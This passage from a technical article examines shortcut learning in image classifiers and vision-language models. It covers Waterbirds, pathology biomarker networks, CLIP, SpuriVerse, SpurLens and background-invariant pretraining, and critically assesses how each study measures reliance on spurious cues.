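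The utility scores are low. By comparison, the Waterbirds background would score roughly two thirds on a scale where 1 means the attribute determines the label. To test whether such weak correlations matter, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, with the same utility as the real attributes, and trained classifiers on these images. When they reversed the relation between mark and diagnosis in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and misleading in every test image.

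A high score indicates a risk but does not show that a classifier relies on the attribute. The team also froze a trained cancer classifier and refitted its last layer to predict the year, which it did almost perfectly. The classifier's features therefore contained the year, though it may have given the year little weight in its diagnoses. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the approach, provides better support for it. The paper compared the scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the scores reliably identified artefacts people could hardly see.

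The method can rank only recorded attributes, so it could not directly assess rulers, which were not among the ISIC attributes in the audit. It also cannot distinguish shortcuts from useful evidence. If age, a legitimate risk factor for skin cancer, had scored as high as the year, a doctor would have had to decide that it was acceptable.

### Stratifying tumour samples

In pathology, the attribute can be a property of the tumour itself. Researchers train networks to predict from a microscope image whether a tumour has a particular mutation or other biomarker, which normally requires a molecular test. A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, led by the University of Warwick, examined such networks using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The university summarises the study in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting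 true biology*.

One of the labels was a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a different abnormality of the tumour's DNA. A network that recognises MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without detecting any effect of the mutation. The team tested for this by measuring accuracy within subgroups, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. According to the University of Warwick, accuracy fell substantially in these subgroups.

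They also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumour grade that a pathologist assigns from the tissue's appearance. On some tasks the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, and the grade alone reached about 75%. The grade serves as a baseline here, as the background-only classifier did for Waterbirds. It matches most of the networks' apparent success, though the comparison doesn't show that the networks' predictions rely on the grade.

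Stratifying can also remove real evidence. If a mutation makes a tumour grow in a more disordered way, the tumour's higher grade is partly an effect of the mutation. Comparing only high-grade tumours removes that part of the signal, so accuracy would fall even for a network that had learned it correctly. MSI and grade therefore need a biological argument about what causes what, as well as the statistical test.

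A Harvard-led team found that four pathology models had unequal accuracy by race, gender or age in about 29% of diagnostic tasks across 20 types of cancer, SciTechDaily reported in December 2025. The models could extract demographic information from the slides, and some gaps remained even when the groups had similar numbers of samples. The researchers concluded that the models used patterns linked to demographics.

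Unequal accuracy alone would be weak evidence for this, but an intervention provided stronger evidence. The team retrained the models to separate types of cancer while relying less on demographic differences, and the disparities fell by about 88%. The retraining may also have improved the features in other ways.

### When context is legitimate evidence

People also use the surroundings to recognise things, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. A classifier that ignored all context would do worse on many ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their standard network needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every photograph that the network classified correctly at first but misclassified after they pasted the object onto a random background, including errors caused by the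 pasting itself.

Probability theory gives a standard for how much weight context should have. Suppose that the look of the animal, $s$, does not depend on the background $b$ once the class is known. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{cow} \mid s, b)}{p(\text{camel} \mid s, b)} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{cow})}{p(s \mid \text{camel})} \times \frac{p(\text{cow} \mid b)}{p(\text{camel} \mid b)} .$$

If 95% of the animals on sand are camels, sand favours "camel" by 19 to 1. In the earlier example with fog, a cow-like outline favoured "cow" by only 9 to 1, so "camel" was the better answer. A clear outline might favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, and "cow" would then be ahead by about 53 to 1 even on sand. If a classifier uses context correctly, the background should therefore change its answer when the object is unclear, but hardly ever when it is clear.

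By this standard, the peafowl with firemen is a plain failure. Every network in the table named the bird in all the pictures without firemen, so the bird is easy to recognise, and no reasonable weight on firemen should make a network label it a truck. A fall in average accuracy on Mixed-Rand is harder to judge, because even an ideal classifier would lose some accuracy on the unclear objects when backgrounds no longer predict the class as they did in training. Xiao and colleagues point out that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs, and conclude that the networks depend on the background more than people do. A researcher could test this by swapping backgrounds separately for clear and unclear objects.

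Texture is a borderline case of a spurious cue, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. A 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues separated texture from shape using pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Relying on texture is reasonable for photographs but fails for drawings, where the texture is missing.

The formula also assumes that the link between class and context is the same wherever people use the classifier. If a hospital has a high rate of pneumonia, using that rate can improve the diagnosis of its own patients, but it is an error to use it for patients at another hospital. In the BRAF example, a network that relies on MSI could still help to choose which tumours to send for a molecular test, because the two abnormalities are correlated. It could not replace the test, because doctors use the result to choose a treatment and the network would be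 wrong for patients who have only one of the abnormalities.

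## Whether training on captions removes the problem

Unlike a label such as "waterbird", a caption such as "a puffin on a cliff" names the bird's surroundings as well as the bird. If shortcuts came from coarse labels, models trained on captions should rely less on shortcuts.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. According to *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (2024), CLIP learned from more than 400 million pictures with captions from the web. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusts both networks so that each picture's embedding is most similar to that of its own caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant, the loss on picture $i$ is

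$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} .$$

CLIP's training loss uses cross-entropy for picking the caption that goes with each picture, with the captions in the batch as the classes. A corresponding term is used for picking the picture that goes with each caption. To classify pictures without task-specific training (zero-shot classification), a user puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture.

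Training on captions can still reward a model for using the background. Suppose a model has to match a photo of a duck on a pond to its caption in a batch of 30,000 pairs, and 30 of the captions mention a pond. A model that recognises only the pond can narrow the choice from 30,000 captions to 30, which lowers the loss on that photo from 10.3 to 3.4 nats. This removes two thirds of the loss, about the same share as the background removes in Waterbirds with two labels. To remove the rest, the model has to recognise the duck or some other detail. But because the pond is a correct part of the caption, this training does not discourage the model from using it.

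### Waterbirds without Waterbirds training

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives CLIP's accuracy for each group in Waterbirds. In *SpurLens* (2025), Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues tested three open multimodal language models, which write answers to questions about pictures. They listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds, then asked the models whether the picture contained one.

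| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.3% | 70.1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All four models do worse on both classes when the background is unusual for the bird. None of them learned the task from the Waterbirds training set, so the 95% correlation in that set cannot explain this drop. The worst group for Qwen and Llama is landbirds on water, whereas for the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained it was very probably waterbirds on land. Waterbirds are the rarer class in the training set, which affects only models trained on it.

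CLIP's result depends heavily on the model version and the prompt wording. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) averaged 40 sentences per class and measured a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% for a CLIP model trained on a public collection of captioned pictures. Roder and Schweighofer report 31.5% for CLIP. In their tests, Qwen3-VL, a newer multimodal model, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background.

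The class names may be part of the cause. Few captions contain the word "landbird", and a model could reasonably read "waterbird" as a bird in or near water. The definition in Hosseini and colleagues' question should have reduced this problem, but the gaps remained. "Yes" can also be the right answer when the pasted bird is a landbird, because some Waterbirds scenes contain stray birds.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) avoids that fault and tests the cause more directly. The team rebuilt Waterbirds without the scenes that contained birds. In each model, they found the ten components most associated with location but not with the kind of bird, and replaced their outputs with the average over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, and average accuracy rose too. The models had therefore been using unnecessary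 information about location.

Hosseini and colleagues doubt that Waterbirds is a suitable test for multimodal models. A model may fail because the pasted pictures look unlike anything in its training data, whatever the background. The dataset was also designed to train a classifier on a skewed correlation and then test it on images where the correlation doesn't hold, but a model that skips this training is never exposed to the correlation. Their CelebA results illustrate this, as Qwen2-VL correctly answered that 96.6% of blond men had blond hair, while the ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues got most of them wrong. Qwen2-VL still showed a slight association between blond hair and women, wrongly calling 25% of the non-blond women blond but only 18% of the non-blond men. Some of these errors come from ambiguous hair colours and noisy labels.

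### Fine-tuning on skewed data

Engineers often use labelled photographs to adapt a caption-trained model to a task. Zaazou and Thomas did this on Waterbirds with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each picture-caption pair instead of using softmax. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training pictures.

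| Training on Waterbirds | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| New last layer only | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |

When 5% of the training images break the correlation, training helps, probably because the model learns from the labelled images what "waterbird" means. Without such images, worst-group accuracy falls to less than half its zero-shot value. Most of this fall occurs even when only a new last layer is trained, so a large fall does not require any damage to the features. Training on captions therefore gives little protection against a perfect correlation in the final task's training data. The ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that Roder and Schweighofer trained without such images had slightly higher worst-group accuracy,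 33.4%, although the training settings differed.

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a common way to preserve a model's general abilities, did not help either. After averaging, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 67.0% with exceptions and 22.0% without. Last-layer retraining, which needs exceptions, reached 91.3%.

### Animals in uncommon surroundings

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang et al., 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on ice, and uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. The dataset has no birds pasted onto backgrounds and no unusual class names. Wang and colleagues found that uncommon surroundings lowered the accuracy of many CLIP models, with different architectures and training data, but had a limited effect on classifiers trained on ImageNet.

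This result contradicts the idea that captions remove shortcuts, but it does not show that ImageNet labels are better. Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that sharply lowered a CLIP model's accuracy, so the test favours models that make different mistakes. Earlier tests had the opposite bias, because researchers built them around the shortcuts of ImageNet classifiers. A fair comparison would need backgrounds chosen without reference to either kind of model.

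Zaazou and Thomas used CounterAnimal for two-way choices between similar birds. When zero-shot SigLIP 2 had to tell bramblings from bulbuls, its worst-group accuracy was 36.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The class names in this test are ordinary species names.

Objects, as well as backgrounds, can mislead these models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* reports that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet's "baby pacifier" class was 30.8% for pictures without a baby's face and 100% for pictures with one. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Image search shows similar effects. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used AIMv2, another image-text model, to search a set of portraits for "good", and smiling faces were over-represented among the results.

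### SpuriVerse

Multimodal language models answer many kinds of question, so researchers cannot list in advance every attribute that might mislead them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from mistakes instead:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and people accepted 194 of these. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the picture shows sunlight.
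3. For each remaining question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 questions, each with a different spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on them. They highlight Qwen-VL-Max's 37.1% as the best score, but it is the best only among the closed models, and two open models reached 37.9%. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

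Selecting only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly lowers scores by design. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them in the final test, and other models with similar training data are likely to share some of its mistakes. The selection does not affect random guessing, so scores below chance are unsurprising and do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. The 124 questions make up only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, although the strict filters probably missed some shortcuts.

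The generated pictures provide better evidence because they vary the cue. But with ten pictures of each kind, a model that got half of them right regardless of the cue would pass the 30-point filter about 13% of the time. Three models had a chance to pass it on each question, so some of the 124 correlations may be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were not used in the selection, scored 50.0% and 51.5% on the generated pictures with the cue, compared with 85.5% and 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

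Instructions helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its score rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on some of the correlations and tested it on others. Training on the original questions raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on generated pictures with misleading cues raised it to 78.4%.

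Yang and colleagues interpret this as a general skill of ignoring shortcuts. But the most obvious answer was wrong for every training picture, so the model may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which fits both explanations, since obvious cues usually lead to the correct answer on those questions. Also, the held-out fifth of the data contains only about 25 original questions.

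### SpurLens and a model from 2026

The 15 models in SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier. Hosseini and colleagues include a newer one in their results, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026. Their method, SpurLens, searches for misleading cues automatically. They use GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue appears. They then ask the tested model whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking, and compare the answers.

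The table gives the results averaged over the classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A false "yes" is a "yes" answer for an object that is not in the photograph.

| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | False "yes", with cue | False "yes", without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
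| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5 does better than Qwen2-VL in every column. But its recognition gap on 100 ImageNet classes is 13.8 points, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using the gaps to rank models, because the method looks for strong cues and may miss the strongest one for a given model.

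The method also reports only the cue with the largest gap for each class, which overstates the influence of a typical cue. Selecting the largest gap would produce some gap by chance, but a comparison with a random baseline indicates that chance does not explain the results. A harder problem is that the photographs are unedited, so they may differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would lower recognition regardless of the missing road. This objection applies less to the false "yes" answers, because the object is absent from those photographs.

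Hosseini and colleagues then removed the language model and trained simple classifiers on features from the image network alone. The average gap was about 6 points, close to the 5.9 points for the full Qwen2-VL on the same classes. They conclude that the bias is in the image network. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled photographs and could have learned the correlation from them, and the size of the gap did change with the make-up of that training set.

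The later parts of a multimodal model matter too. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 made fewer false claims about objects after further training that adjusted only the language model and the layer connecting it to the image network.

### Pretraining against the background

Zaazou and Thomas try to remove the background from the image features before the network sees the final task. Their method assumes that the embedding $z$ of a picture is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part:

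$$z \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}} .$$

One method pastes each bird onto ten random scenes and averages the ten embeddings to get a target for that bird. Averaging keeps the part of the embedding that represents the bird, while the differences between the backgrounds largely cancel. The method then trains the image network to produce an embedding close to that target when the bird appears on any background.

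To check the assumption, Zaazou and Thomas took 300,000 pictures of objects pasted onto backgrounds and compared each picture's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. They suggest that this additive structure keeps the background prominent in caption-trained models and may explain their errors. But image embeddings from these models all point in broadly similar directions. If any two pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.7, the test would give 0.76 even when the pasted picture was unrelated to the object and background. Part of the difference between models may therefore come from this general similarity rather than from how they combine objects and backgrounds.

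The table compares three versions of the image network. The last layer of each was trained on Waterbirds pictures in which the type of bird always matched the background. The network in the middle row was trained on the same pasted pictures as the one in the last row, but with ordinary cross-entropy on the labels "waterbird" and "landbird".

| Earlier training of the image network | CLIP, worst group | SigLIP 2, worst group |
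|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Captions, then coarse labels on random backgrounds | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Captions, then background-invariant targets | 91.8% | 92.7% |

Zaazou and Thomas believe they are the first to exceed 90% accuracy when bird type and background are perfectly correlated in the training set. But their network had already seen the missing combinations during pretraining, which used birds from CUB pasted onto scenes from Places, the same sources as Waterbirds. They excluded every bird in the validation and test sets, which leaves essentially the birds of the Waterbirds training set on new backgrounds. The method therefore resembles background replacement. Roder and Schweighofer used background replacement with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and reached a similar accuracy, also under a perfect correlation, so caption training is evidently not necessary for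 this result.

The method also helps on natural photographs, not just on images with pasted birds. In both CounterAnimal bird tasks, it raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original networks. In a test with vehicles, every car in the training pictures appeared on grass and every truck on water. The method raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although its pretraining had included no trucks.

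The improvement came with a loss of zero-shot accuracy in CLIP, which fell from 81% to 1% on ocean scenes and from 93% to zero on classrooms. Further training can also weaken the invariance. When Zaazou and Thomas later fine-tuned the whole network on the skewed Waterbirds set, worst-group accuracy declined sharply, so they recommend training only a new last layer.

### Separating the labels from the data

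Besides having captions instead of class labels, CLIP was trained on hundreds of times as many photographs as an ImageNet classifier, and these came from different sources and show different combinations of objects and places. If CLIP does better on one test and worse on another, the captions may not be the cause. Even among caption-trained models, other differences can matter more than the amount of data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that CLIPpy, a variant designed to group the parts of a picture into objects, was less sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than CLIP, although it was trained on 12 million pictures and CLIP on 400 million.

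Caption-trained models also associate objects with their surroundings, so a coarse class label is not necessary for a shortcut. This does not show that coarse labels are harmless, since captions may encourage models to use the background for a different reason.

Zaazou and Thomas's pretraining experiment is a cleaner comparison because it changes the pictures and keeps the coarse labels. With the same two labels and the same loss, random backgrounds raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 71.4%, which is about 70% of the gain from the full method. Two coarse targets were enough once the backgrounds no longer matched the classes. The network still reached 90.2% on Waterbirds when Zaazou and Thomas replaced the individual targets with two random ones, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds.

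Those two targets were not enough for other tasks. On CounterAnimal, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 11.7% at telling bramblings from bulbuls and 7.1% at telling ptarmigans from prairie chickens. All four are landbirds, so the training had pushed both birds in each pair towards the same point. This resembles class collapse, but collapse alone would leave a classifier guessing between the two birds, with about 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was only 23.1% and 14.7%, so the remaining features must have led the classifier to the wrong bird, perhaps through the background.

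To isolate the effect of captions, researchers would have to train the same network on the same photographs twice, once with class labels and once with captions. A third run could use captions that name the animal but leave out the scene. If that network relied less on the background than the one trained on full captions, what the captions describe would matter as well as how detailed they are.
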